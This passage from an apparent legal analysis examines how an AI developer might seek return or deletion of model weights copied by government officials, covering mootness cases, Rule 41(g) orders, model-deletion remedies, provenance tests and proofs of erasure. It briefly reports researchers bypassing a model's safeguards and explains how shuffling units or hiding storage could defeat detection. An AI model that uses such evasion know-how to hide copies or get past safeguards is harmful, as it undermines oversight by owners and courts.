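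Pine objects that standstill orders imply the seizure might be valid. A developer can avoid this objection by requesting a full injunction and, in the same motion, asking for the standstill terms to apply if any court suspends the injunction. The trial judge cannot bind a higher court, so the developer's lawyers should have the same terms ready to file there as soon as the government appeals.

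## Whether a case survives once the copy is made

If no court stops the copying, officials will have the weights before any judge decides whether they had a right to them. The government may then argue that the case is moot because the harm has already happened. Federal courts can decide only live disputes, so a judge who agreed would dismiss the case without ruling on whether the officials broke the law.

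The government would find it hard to show that the case is moot. A case is moot only if a court can no longer give the winning side any effective relief, so a case can continue if even a partial remedy is possible.

### The Scientology tapes

The Supreme Court applied this test to copied information in *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992). The dispute concerned two tapes of July 1980 conversations between Church officials and their lawyers. The Church had sued someone in a California court for acquiring the tapes unlawfully, and that court told its clerk to hold them until the case ended.

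In 1984 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was investigating the tax returns of the Church's founder, L. Ron Hubbard. It served the clerk with a summons, and the clerk let its agents examine and copy the tapes. The Church obtained a temporary restraining order that required the IRS to give its copies and notes to a federal court. The IRS then asked a federal judge to enforce the summons. The Church objected that the law protects conversations with lawyers. The dispute reached the Supreme Court and then returned to the trial court, which ordered the clerk to comply.

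The Church appealed and asked for a stay, but did not get one. The clerk delivered copies to the IRS while the appeal was pending, and in September 1991 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot because the agency already had the copies.

All nine justices disagreed. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that a court could not "withdraw all knowledge or information" that the agents had picked up, and that it was too late for a fully satisfactory remedy. But the agency was injuring the Church by keeping the tapes, even if it had only copies. A court could order the government to return or destroy every copy, and that was enough for the case to continue.

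The government had also argued that the tax statute only let a court decide whether to enforce the summons, which left nothing to decide once the clerk had obeyed it. Stevens answered by citing appeals court decisions on similar demands by the Federal Trade Commission, which held that courts could still order the documents returned. In one, the D.C. Circuit had said that a court could also make the commission "destroy any records derived from them". Although the judges were thinking of paperwork, a developer would quote that phrase if officials had used its weights to make derivative models.

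The Church also wanted the IRS barred from using what it had learned. Stevens agreed that this would do more to restore the earlier situation. But the agency might never use the information, so a court that forbade its use might be ruling on a hypothetical question, which federal courts may not do. He left the point undecided. The objection would be weaker if officials were already running a copied model every day.

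The Ninth Circuit revived the Church's appeal in *United States of America v. Frank Zolin* (1993), more than eight years after the agents first copied the tapes. It told its clerk to set new dates for the briefs but did not decide whether the IRS had been entitled to the tapes.

### Montgomery Ward gets its stores back

The government can sometimes avoid a ruling by returning what it seized, as it did with Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and retail company that it seized twice during the Second World War. President Roosevelt ordered the first seizure on April 25, 1944, after the company's chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow a federal labor board's orders. According to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), the government returned the company on May 9, while a federal judge was still considering whether the seizure was legal.

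With the second seizure, in December 1944, the government itself sued, asking the court to declare the seizure lawful and to stop the company from interfering. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the trial judge found that the government had no authority to hold the property but suspended his judgment during the appeal. Officials therefore kept the stores, and the appeals court then ruled for the government. It read a statute that allowed the seizure of plants used in war production as covering a company that mostly distributed goods.

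Montgomery Ward asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) recounts that federal authorities returned the property at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before the government filed its response. They had held it for almost ten months. On November 5 the Court took the case and, in the same two-sentence order, set aside the appeals court's judgment and told the trial court to dismiss the case as moot.

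The timing of the government's decision to give up the stores looks tactical, but the war had ended, and with it the main reason for holding them. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won anyway on the wording of the statute. It also mattered that the government was the one suing, because once it gave up the property, it no longer needed the declaration or injunction it had asked for. A company suing for its losses would still have had a claim to pursue.

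Because the Supreme Court never ruled on the Montgomery Ward seizure, the government could still make the same broad claims about presidential power seven years later. When its lawyers defended the steel seizure in the trial court, they copied most of that argument almost word for word from their Montgomery Ward briefs.

The IRS could not end the Scientology case in the same way because it wanted to keep the tapes. With model weights, officials who keep a copy have a worse chance of avoiding a ruling than officials who seize something they can easily give back, even though the copy does the lasting damage. A court can still order relief while the government holds the copy, so the government would at least have to give it up to escape review.

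### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A recent dispute over Anthropic's models also ended before a court could rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

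Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter to block the technique and that the government lifted the controls on June 30. Access returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to some future models for testing before release, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

This interference was about as reversible as Sawyer's possession of the mills. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights of a model used over the internet never leave Anthropic's servers. The government had restricted who could use the models without copying them, so it had nothing to give back when it lifted the restriction.

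In the meantime, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech had gone to court. The California company, which makes software for lawyers, relied on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company sued in Washington on June 23, asked the judge to cancel the order, and signaled that it would seek an injunction. The controls ended a week later. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge decided whether the order was lawful.

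If Legion had continued, it could have relied on an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The exception requires that the government's action end too quickly for the courts to finish reviewing it, and that there be a reasonable expectation that the same plaintiff will face it again. The order easily meets the first requirement. It lasted 18 days, and in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) the Supreme Court treated two years as too short.

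The second requirement would have been harder for Legion to meet. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said that every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption", but Legion would have needed evidence that the government was likely to cut off a model that Legion itself relied on. Anthropic could have made a stronger argument because it keeps releasing new models and had already fought the government over the supply-chain label that year.

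A developer would rarely need this exception while officials still had its weights, because the court could order them to give up the copy. The exception would matter more if officials copied a model, used it for a few weeks and then deleted it.

### If officials keep the copy

The government might admit that it has the weights but argue that the court can no longer do anything useful. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *Church of Scientology*. A judge can order officials to return or destroy the copy, regardless of what they remember. The government could respond that Stevens described the Church's injury as an affront to privacy, whereas a developer mainly fears harm to its business. But he also relied on people's interest in possessing their own records, and a developer could add that exclusivity is central to property in a trade secret.

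A developer has to keep asking for the copy back if its case is to survive. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security demanded wage records for 15 businesses from Delaware, which opposed the demand in court. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Dismisses Delaware Appeal in DHS Records Clash* (2026) reports that the state handed over the records on May 28 and its own lawyers then told the appeals court the case was moot. The court dismissed the appeal the day they asked. Neither side was asking for the records to be returned, so the court had no reason to consider whether it could order that. A developer that has to hand over its weights should therefore say it is doing so under protest and continue its appeal.

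### If officials delete the copy

Deleting the weights is the closest equivalent to returning Montgomery Ward's stores. The government could do this shortly before a hearing and tell the judge that the dispute is over. But under the voluntary cessation rule, defendants cannot end a case just by stopping what they were sued for, since they could start again as soon as the judge dismissed it.

The Supreme Court also applied the rule to the government in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued the FBI in 2013 for putting him on the No Fly List. The FBI later took him off it and promised not to put him back "based on the currently available information". A defendant in this position has a "formidable burden" to show that the conduct "cannot reasonably be expected to recur" (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*).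 The FBI had not met that burden, because its promise left open whether it would put Fikre back on the list if he did the same sort of things again.

A statement that the government has no current plans to copy a developer's weights would have the same weakness, as would a promise limited to one model. If officials took the weights because they wanted the most capable model available, they will have the same reason to take the next one.

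Judges do accept firmer assurances. In April 2025 the D.C. Circuit dismissed another No Fly List case after the government said it had taken the man off the list and would not put him back (Bloomberg Law, *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal*, 2025). Judges may also accept that an emergency is over. In *Eden, LLC v. Jim Justice* (2022), the Fourth Circuit found a challenge to West Virginia's pandemic restrictions moot because the governor had ended them and there was no reasonable chance he would bring them back. If the government seized weights during a war, it could make a similar argument when the war ended.

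The government would also have to show that it had deleted everything. If a contractor might still have a copy, or an agency might still be running a derivative model, the judge can still order a remedy. The Social Security Administration's corrections are a good reason not to rely on an agency's first account of where its files are. But the developer may be unable to test the government's evidence. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote separately in *Fikre* that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case is moot.

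### What happens to a ruling the developer has already won

Suppose the developer wins in the trial court, and the government deletes the copy while its appeal is pending. If the appeals court finds the case moot, it may also vacate the ruling, leaving it without legal force. Lawyers name this practice after *United States v. Munsingwear* (1950). It is meant to protect people who lost and then, through no fault of their own, could not finish their appeal. The Second Circuit followed it in May 2026 in *American Association of University Professors v. United States Department of Justice*, when it held that a case brought to it on appeal by two unions of academics and teachers had become moot and vacated the trial court's order.

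In the Montgomery Ward case, vacatur helped the owner by removing an appeals court's ruling in favor of the seizure. But a government that had lost could try to use vacatur to get rid of a ruling against it. The Supreme Court limited this in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994), which held that a losing party that settles should not normally get the judgment vacated. The reasoning seems to cover a losing party that voluntarily ends the dispute in some other way.

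But courts may be more generous to the government. After the Pentagon lost a case about noncitizens in the armed forces, it withdrew the disputed policy during its appeal. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit held the case moot and saw no indication that the Pentagon had acted to evade review. A developer should therefore look for evidence of why officials deleted its weights when they did. If they used the model for a year and deleted it the night before a brief was due, a judge might reasonably suspect that they wanted to avoid a ruling.

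### If the model becomes obsolete

A developer's lead may last only a few months, so better models may be free to download before the court decides the case. That would make a deletion order less valuable, but it would not make the case moot. The Supreme Court has said that a case is not moot while the parties have a concrete interest in the outcome, "however small". The Scientology tapes were twelve years old when Stevens wrote for the Court that the Church could still ask for them back.

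Old weights may also still matter after newer models outscore them, because the developer may have built its current model by training an earlier one further. Officials who study the earlier weights might then learn about weaknesses that the two models share. The government's argument would be much stronger if the developer had since published the same weights itself, because deleting one copy would then achieve almost nothing. The developer would probably have to rely on a claim for money.

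Keeping the case alive does not make up for lost time. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion told the court AI develops so fast that it could never recover the ground it lost while Fable 5 was unavailable. Restoring access after 18 days ended the interference but did not undo that loss, and a suit that only asked a judge to cancel the order could not have undone it either.

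### If Congress approves the seizure afterwards

Congress can sometimes authorize an official's act after the fact. American officials collected import duties in the Philippines on a president's order, and the Supreme Court found they had no authority to do so. Congress then passed a law approving the collection. The Court upheld that law in *United States v. Heinszen & Co.* (1907), even though importers had already sued for refunds.

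The importers lost because the law had changed, not because their case was, strictly speaking, moot. A developer could lose for the same reason if it relied only on the argument that won the steel case, that the President had no power to order the seizure. The government would need a law that clearly covered the earlier copying. A law that only allowed future seizures would not authorize what officials had already done, though it might allow them to keep the weights from then on.

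A developer should therefore also make its constitutional claims, because Congress cannot authorize an unreasonable seizure or excuse the government from paying just compensation. Approval by Congress could even strengthen the claim for payment. Judge Pine thought the government might owe nothing for a taking that no statute had authorized, and a later statute would remove that objection.

Congress cannot reopen a court's final judgment for money, but it can change the law behind an injunction that is still in force, such as an order to delete copied weights. If Congress passes a law letting officials keep their copy before they have deleted it, they can ask the judge to lift the order. Officials who have already deleted their copy would have to copy the weights again, which the new law might not allow.

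### A live case without a useful remedy

Mootness is more likely to prevent a ruling on whether the seizure was legal than an order against a copy the government still holds. The government could avoid a ruling on legality by deleting the weights early and convincingly promising not to take them again.

A claim for damages is the best protection against dismissal, because the court can still award money after officials have deleted everything, provided the law lets the developer sue for it. The developer should also ask from the start for the return or destruction of all copies and derivative models, and for an order against using them, because each request gives the judge another reason to keep the case open.

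A developer whose case survives may still get little from it. Stevens had to decide only whether a court could do anything for the Church, and he described return or destruction as a partial remedy. If officials had run a copied model for two years, an order to return or destroy the copy might remove the files from their computers but let the officials keep everything they had produced with it.

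## Orders to return, delete or stop using copies

Daniel Richman, the law professor whose computer the FBI had copied, won a federal court order requiring the government to give up its copies. His case, *Richman v. United States*, is a good guide to what such an order can contain and how officials may respond. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled for him on December 12, 2025, 16 days after he filed his motion. She gave the government three days to certify that it had complied, but it took 47 days.

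### The order in Richman's case

In 2017 Richman let the FBI copy his computer so that it could find and delete four memos by his friend James Comey, the former FBI director. In 2019 and 2020 the government got four warrants to search that copy and his online accounts for evidence of leaks. It apparently never separated the files the warrants covered from the rest, so it still had his medical information, photographs and clients' confidential messages in 2025, when an agent searched some of the files without a warrant.

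Rule 41(g) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a person aggrieved by an unlawful search and seizure ask a court to return the property. Courts treat the request as civil if prosecutors have not charged that person, so a developer could probably use the rule too. Judge Kollar-Kotelly added that she could also have ordered the return under ordinary principles of equity, the body of law behind injunctions. That helps a developer because a seizure of weights might have nothing to do with a criminal investigation.

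She did not think the government had been wrong to keep Richman's files at first. In *Asinor v. District of Columbia*, a case about arrested people whose phones the police kept for more than a year, the D.C. Circuit (2024) had held that the government must act reasonably in keeping property as well as in taking it. Keeping Richman's files became unreasonable once the 2025 search showed that the government was not protecting them. A developer whose weights were taken without authority would not have to wait for misuse, since the officials would never have had a right to them.

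Judge Kollar-Kotelly then considered four questions that other courts use: whether the government showed "callous disregard" for the owner's rights, whether the owner has an interest in the property and a need for it, whether keeping it would cause irreparable injury, and whether the owner has another adequate remedy. On the second question, the government argued that Richman didn't really want anything back, because he still had his files. The judge's answer, which a developer whose weights had been copied would quote, was that he had a compelling interest in controlling who else could see them.

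A developer would find it harder to rely on her finding of irreparable injury. She based it partly on Richman's privacy and his reputation for keeping confidences. But she also treated the continuing Fourth Amendment violation as irreparable in itself, and that reasoning would cover a company, though some courts limit it to rights such as privacy and free speech.

Courts that grant these motions often return the originals and let the government keep copies. That would not help a developer whose model weights were copied, because the developer still has the originals. But the committee that drafted the rule noted in 1989 that the government might sometimes have to "return or destroy all copies of records that it has seized", and Kollar-Kotelly ordered the government to return every copy.

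Her one exception was that the sealed copy could go to a federal court in Virginia, where the government had prosecuted Comey and might prosecute him again. That court could let Richman argue against any warrant to open it. The legal blog emptywheel's *Colleen Kollar-Kotelly’s Baby-Splitting with Dan Richman’s Devices* (2025) found this tidy but doubted that it was just. A judge in a case about weights would have less need to leave a sealed copy with a court, because the government could demand another copy from the developer if it later won its appeal.

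Richman also asked the judge to stop the government from using what it had learned from the files. In the Scientology tapes case, the Supreme Court had left open whether a court could order this. The judge refused for two reasons. She could not block evidence in someone else's prosecution, and an injunction should do no more than repair the plaintiff's own injury. Richman's injury was mostly a loss of privacy and control, so he would gain little if agents stopped following leads about other people. The second reason might help a developer, because if officials are running its model for free and ignoring its contract terms, that use is a large part of the injury.

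### The government's objections

On December 15, shortly before the deadline, the government filed an emergency motion objecting that the order might force it to destroy lawfully obtained evidence, reveal classified or privileged information, and break the rules on keeping federal records. Kollar-Kotelly rejected nearly all of these objections on December 23, in her second opinion in *Richman v. United States*. She had not ordered anyone to destroy anything, and the sealed copy would preserve whatever records the government had to keep. The old warrants did not help the government either, because it admitted that it could not identify a separate set of files that they covered. She changed the order only to let the government delete a Comey memo that officials had classified after Richman received it.

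She also explained that the government had to return printouts of Richman's messages but could keep memos that its agents and lawyers had written after reading them. A derivative model could resemble either one. If officials train copied weights a little further, the result is mostly the same numbers with small changes, like a printout with notes in the margin. A new model trained on the copied model's answers need not contain any of the original numbers, so the government would compare it to a memo.

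Meanwhile, on December 15, the government's lawyers promised not to share the files without permission, but later that day officials gave another complete copy to a security officer in Washington. The judge found out three days later, when the government asked to leave a copy with a Justice Department security group instead of the Virginia court. Richman's lawyers replied that "the fox must not be permitted to guard the henhouse", and the judge denied the request.

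The government also offered to give Richman a copy of his files and keep the originals. emptywheel's *The Government Attempts to Gag Dan Richman* quotes the proposed order and calls it the opposite of what Kollar-Kotelly had ordered. Under such an arrangement, a developer would get only a spare copy of its own model.

On December 27, in another order in *Richman v. United States*, the judge refused to let the government search the files again for classified material without a warrant. The docket shows that the government had requested five extensions by January 20, 2026. It certified compliance on January 28. On February 20 it asked to delete more of Richman's material, and she agreed the same day. It is unclear why the government still had this material, although she may have anticipated the request in her last extension.

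Weights are a few very large files, so they may be easier to track down than all of one professor's digital files. But a 47-day delay would use up about half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December 2026.

Kerr (2025), in *Searching Old Digital Haystacks*, asked what it means to return digital data. He pointed out that if the government has to delete its own copy, Richman's motion could work like a motion to suppress evidence, made on Comey's behalf. Kollar-Kotelly dealt with this concern by allowing the sealed copy. The concern hardly arises with weights, unless the government wants to use them as evidence in a prosecution.

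An official might also take a copy for personal gain, as a whistleblower alleged about the Social Security data. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cannon v. USA* (2026), FBI agents had lawfully seized $585,000 in cash, and one of them stole $218,200 of it. The court rejected the government's argument that sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue the government only with its consent, barred the owner's claim under Rule 41(g). But while the government can replace stolen cash with other cash, giving the owner another copy of the weights would do nothing about the one the official took.

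### Model deletion orders

*Richman* gives a developer little help with derivative models, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made several companies destroy models built from data they should not have used. The first well-known example is its 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and used their photos to develop face recognition technology for sale to businesses. The order required Everalbum to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information collected from users, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

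In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted a similar order and paid $1.5 million over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Rite Aid's 2023 settlement over face recognition in its stores went further by requiring the company to tell outside parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. A developer would want the same term for contractors who had received its weights.

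These orders show that regulators think a wrongdoer may have to give up a model along with the data. Because the companies agreed to the orders in settlements, they don't show that a judge would impose the same remedy on an unwilling agency. The FTC has no authority to impose it on the Pentagon. A developer would have to rely on the judge's general power to fashion a remedy, and perhaps on the old D.C. Circuit remark about destroying records derived from wrongly obtained documents.

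A judge would probably also hesitate over the words "in whole or in part". They make sense for a company that had no right to the photos and can train again. But a military model might get a small part of its ability from the developer's weights and the rest from years of classified data, and destroying it could seem disproportionate. If officials only trained the developer's weights further, nearly everything in the result depends on the copy, and the argument for deletion is much stronger. For a mixed model, the judge could instead order a neutral custodian to hold it unused until the developer's lead has passed, as in a head-start injunction. The agency would keep its own contribution but be unable to use it for some months.

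### Finding the descendants

Before a judge can order the government to return, delete or stop using copies, someone has to work out which of the government's models derive from the developer's. A test can often determine this if both sets of weights are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes one.

A language model contains many thousands of small computing units arranged in layers. One can swap two units within a layer, along with their connections, without changing anything the model does. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have no reason to hold their units in matching order. A model made by further training inherits its parent's order. The test measures how well the two models match unit by unit, then shuffles one model's units many times and measures again:

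p = (1 + number of shuffled copies that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If none of 999 shuffled copies matches as well as the real model, p is 0.001. If the models were independent, a result that strong would occur at most once in a thousand tests, whatever data their developers had used. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

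An official who wanted to hide a copy could defeat this version by shuffling the units, which takes almost no effort. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches units in the two models that respond alike to the same text. It still works after shuffling and some changes of design, and it can identify which parts of one model came from another. The researchers used it, for example, to work out how Meta had cut down an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to start a three-billion-parameter one. Unlike the first test's p-values, the second's carry no exact guarantee, though they behaved correctly in the experiments.

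Neither version detects a model that officials trained from scratch on the copied model's answers. Such a model starts from independent random numbers, so "independent" is the correct test result. A positive result shows only that two models are related, which proves little if both descend from the same open-weight model. If a custodian checks 300 unrelated government models and flags every one with p below 0.01, about three will be flagged by chance. The custodian should set a much lower threshold, which a strong match in the weights can easily meet.

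If the government won't release its weights even to a custodian, a test may have to rely on the model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another, by giving both the same prompts and checking whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those the test flagged were real descendants, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the descendants. A judge might accept that as a reason to order a closer inspection, but hardly as a reason to destroy a defense system. The largest models tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

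A developer can do better if it recorded the order of its training data. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and a descendant inherits this pattern. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues checked whether a suspect model's memorization of training texts followed the order in which the original was trained on them. They tested more than 40 descendants of open models with one to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of so close a match by luck was around one in a hundred million or lower. The method needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the texts, so the developer would still need a court order to get them.

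Models trained only on another model's answers are the hardest to trace. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a hidden statistical mark in a model's text can leave traces in other models that train on it. They could detect the traces with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was marked. But the software that picks each word usually adds the mark, and officials who run copied weights on their own machines can use software that doesn't. The developer would then depend on the agency's own records of its training data.

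### Proving that a copy is gone

Once officials have found the copies and derivatives, the judge will want evidence that they have deleted them. The easiest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Searching government storage for the fingerprint of the developer's weights would quickly find exact copies but miss any copy in which a single bit had changed. The NACDL's *Abidor Rule 41(g) Motion*, published by an association of criminal defense lawyers, raised this objection when the government gave assurances about its "copies" of files from a man's electronic devices. Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory would change far more than one bit. The weight test would still identify the model, but only after somebody had found the file.

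Logs can show who opened the weights and whether several terabytes left the building over the network. They are good evidence that a transfer happened but weaker evidence that none did, because they cover only the machines that keep logs.

Computer scientists have also designed proofs of erasure. Perito and Tsudik (2010) proposed one for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The checker sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for proof that the device holds all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so the device has to overwrite whatever it held before. The proof is only as good as the checker's knowledge of the hardware:

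room for hidden files = actual storage − storage the checker knows about

If an agency declares 100 terabytes of storage but has 103, it can pass the test and keep a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, stored at one byte per parameter, in the undeclared 3 terabytes. It could also copy the model to another machine before the test.

Hardware attestation comes closer to what a judge needs, if somebody sets it up early enough. Some processors can sign a statement about which software they are running, using a secret key built into the chip. A developer could encrypt its weights so that only approved software on such chips can unlock them. Deleting the decryption key would then make every encrypted copy useless, but it would not affect copies that officials made from unencrypted files. The method is also weaker against people who physically control the servers. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated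 an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from up-to-date servers.

All these methods test particular files or machines. None can rule out another copy, because a copy on an undeclared drive leaves no trace on the machines the inspectors examine. The judge therefore has to combine these methods with sworn statements from named officials and penalties for lying.

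### Unlearning

The government might offer to keep a derivative model but remove the developer's contribution from it. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

Current unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had undergone unlearning and trained them on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models recovered 88 percent of their accuracy from before unlearning on other forgotten facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that storing a model at lower precision after unlearning could bring knowledge back. When the unlearning method was designed to keep the model useful, models retained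 an average of 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent at four bits per parameter.

Better unlearning methods would not solve the developer's problem, which is that the government has the whole model. Unlearning is meant to remove particular information that a model shouldn't contain, such as a private address. If officials built a new model starting from the developer's weights, all of its abilities developed from those weights, and removing the developer's contribution would mean starting again from random weights. Unlearning makes more sense for a model whose training data included a modest amount of text generated by the copied model. Even then, the reliable method is to train the model again without that text, which might cost the agency about as much as deletion would.

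### Secrecy

The developer may never be able to run any tests, because the government can refuse to reveal where the copies are. Under the state secrets privilege, the head of a department can formally ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If the judge agrees, the court excludes the evidence, however much the other side needs it.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and wanted about $1.35 billion back from the two companies building it. The companies argued that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. Because nobody could examine that defense without exposing military secrets, the Supreme Court refused to help either side. It left both where they had been on the day they filed suit, so the companies kept the money.

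That result would be disastrous for a developer, because the government already has the copy when the developer files suit and would be allowed to keep it. The developer has a good argument that the ruling doesn't apply, since it was about government contracts. Companies that build secret aircraft can foresee such a risk and negotiate over it, but a developer whose weights officials seized never agreed to anything.

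*Crater Corp. v. Lucent Technologies* (2005) is closer in one way because it involved trade secrets. Crater accused Lucent of misusing its secrets about an underwater connector for fiber-optic cables while working for the government. The government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege. The Federal Circuit accepted the claim but held that the case could not yet be dismissed, because the trial judge had not determined what Crater's secrets were or whether Crater could prove its case without the protected evidence. A developer can describe its own secrets in detail and produce its own weights, but it would struggle to prove who received a copy or that a classified system runs on a derivative of those weights.

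The judge might still grant a remedy without telling the developer much. The agency could list its copies for the judge alone, and a custodian with a security clearance could run the weight test and report only whether the models are related. But the developer would lose the chance to challenge the agency's account. Richman benefited from having that chance, because his lawyers could object when the government tried to keep the sealed copy in its own department. Grand jury secrecy can cause a similar problem. *A “Grand” Embarrassment at the Justice Department* (Bower, 2026) reports that CNN was still trying to unseal records from Richman's case in November 2026, and that the Justice Department was citing grand jury secrecy to keep them closed.

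### Remedies at each stage

The most useful order depends on how far the copy has traveled. Each row of the table adds to the orders above it.

| What officials have done | Order to add | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed the copy | Return or delete every copy and certify this under oath | Someone has an undeclared copy |
| Run the model | Stop using it, and give the judge a list of what it produced | Officials have already acted on its work |
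| Made derivative models | Test the agency's models, then delete or lock up the descendants | A model learned only from the copy's answers |
| Shared the weights | Name each recipient and extend the order to them | Recipients are abroad, or their names are secret |
| Leaked or published the weights | Stop known companies from hosting or selling the model | Strangers have downloaded it |

An injunction binds the agency, its agents and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey. That should cover a contractor holding the files for the agency, but it may not cover a company that received them before the injunction and now uses them for its own business. The developer should therefore add such a company to the lawsuit as a defendant.

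The judge may not know which row applies, as in the Social Security case, so a developer should ask for the first four orders together. If the agency has only one copy and has kept it sealed, the extra terms will require little more than a sworn statement that it has nothing else to report.

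## Compensation after the fact

If no order can restore a developer's exclusivity, the developer can still ask for money. But the prospect of payment gives the government one of its best arguments against an injunction, because courts normally will not stop a taking that the government can pay for later. That rule works badly for an unauthorized seizure, because the government may not owe payment for one, as Judge Pine explained in the steel case.

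### Payment in place of an injunction

Monsanto sued to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using and publishing the company's pesticide data, and the trial judge agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in 1984. It held that a court may not enjoin a taking "duly authorized by law" when the owner can sue the government for compensation afterwards, which left Monsanto with a possible claim for money but no way to keep the data secret.

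The Court repeated the rule in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A Pennsylvania township had required landowners with graves on their property to let visitors in during the day, and Rose Mary Knick called this a taking. The Court held that the government violates the Fifth Amendment as soon as it takes property without paying, so Knick could go straight to federal court. But Chief Justice John Roberts added that courts have no reason to enjoin a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to get compensation.

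The government would cite both cases against a developer that wanted its weights back. The developer could answer that nobody had duly authorized the seizure. If the judge agrees, the rule against injunctions does not apply, but the claim for payment becomes much weaker.

### The basement on Eighth Street

The reason comes from *Hooe v. United States* (1910), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a basement. In 1900 the Civil Service Commission rented a building in Washington for $4,000 a year. The lease excluded the basement, but the Commission moved into it and was still there when the owners sued five years later. The Court of Claims valued the basement at $400 a year and the whole building at no less than $6,000.

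The owners got nothing more. Congress had set aside a fixed sum each year as full payment for the Commission's rent, and Justice John Marshall Harlan held that officials could not commit the government to a larger one. The owners argued that their claim rested on the Constitution, not on a contract. Harlan answered that when an officer takes property without express or implied authority from Congress, the taking "is not the act of the Government", so the owners would have to ask Congress for the money.

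Congress sometimes passes a special act to let the courts hear a claim for compensation. It did so in the dispute behind *United States v. Goltra* (1941), in which an Army engineer had seized boats that the government had leased to a private operator. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the unauthorized seizure itself gave the operator no right to just compensation. A developer could lobby for a similar act, but the politicians it asked might have supported the seizure.

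An owner can also go uncompensated for what officials did before the right official approved it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. North American Co* (1920), a general had taken land for an Army post when only the Secretary of War had the power to do so. The Secretary later approved, but the government owed nothing for what the general had done before then. If an army stays on the land after the approval, the owner can claim compensation for that later occupation. But officials who copy weights one afternoon and get approval the next morning have already finished copying, so the developer would have to argue that keeping the copy is itself a taking.

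In theory, the owner in such a case can instead get an injunction against the officials. The steel companies got theirs in time to help them. But if a developer's injunction comes after the weights are copied, or a higher court suspends it for a day, the developer could end up with neither protection nor payment.

### Unlawful but authorized

Later rulings have narrowed this gap. In the steel case, Justice Black doubted that the companies could recover compensation, and the only decision he cited on the other side was *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949). In *Larson*, a company said that a federal agency had sold it surplus coal and then refused to deliver it. The Supreme Court would not enjoin the head of the agency. It reasoned that an officer who stays within his statutory powers acts for the government even if he commits a wrong, so the company's claim was really against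 the United States. A court could enjoin an officer only if he had exceeded those powers or violated the Constitution. Congress has since made injunctions against agencies much easier to get, but *Larson* still helps owners who want money, because it treats some wrongful acts as the government's own.

The Federal Circuit's *Del-Rio Drilling Programs, Inc. v. United States* (1998) took this further. Del-Rio held federal oil and gas leases in eastern Utah, under land the government held in trust for the Ute Indian Tribe. Officials would not let the company drill without rights-of-way from the tribe, which stopped granting them. Del-Rio sued for $17 million. The trial court dismissed the case because it thought a takings claim had to assume the government had otherwise acted lawfully, and Del-Rio was in effect accusing the officials of misreading the law.

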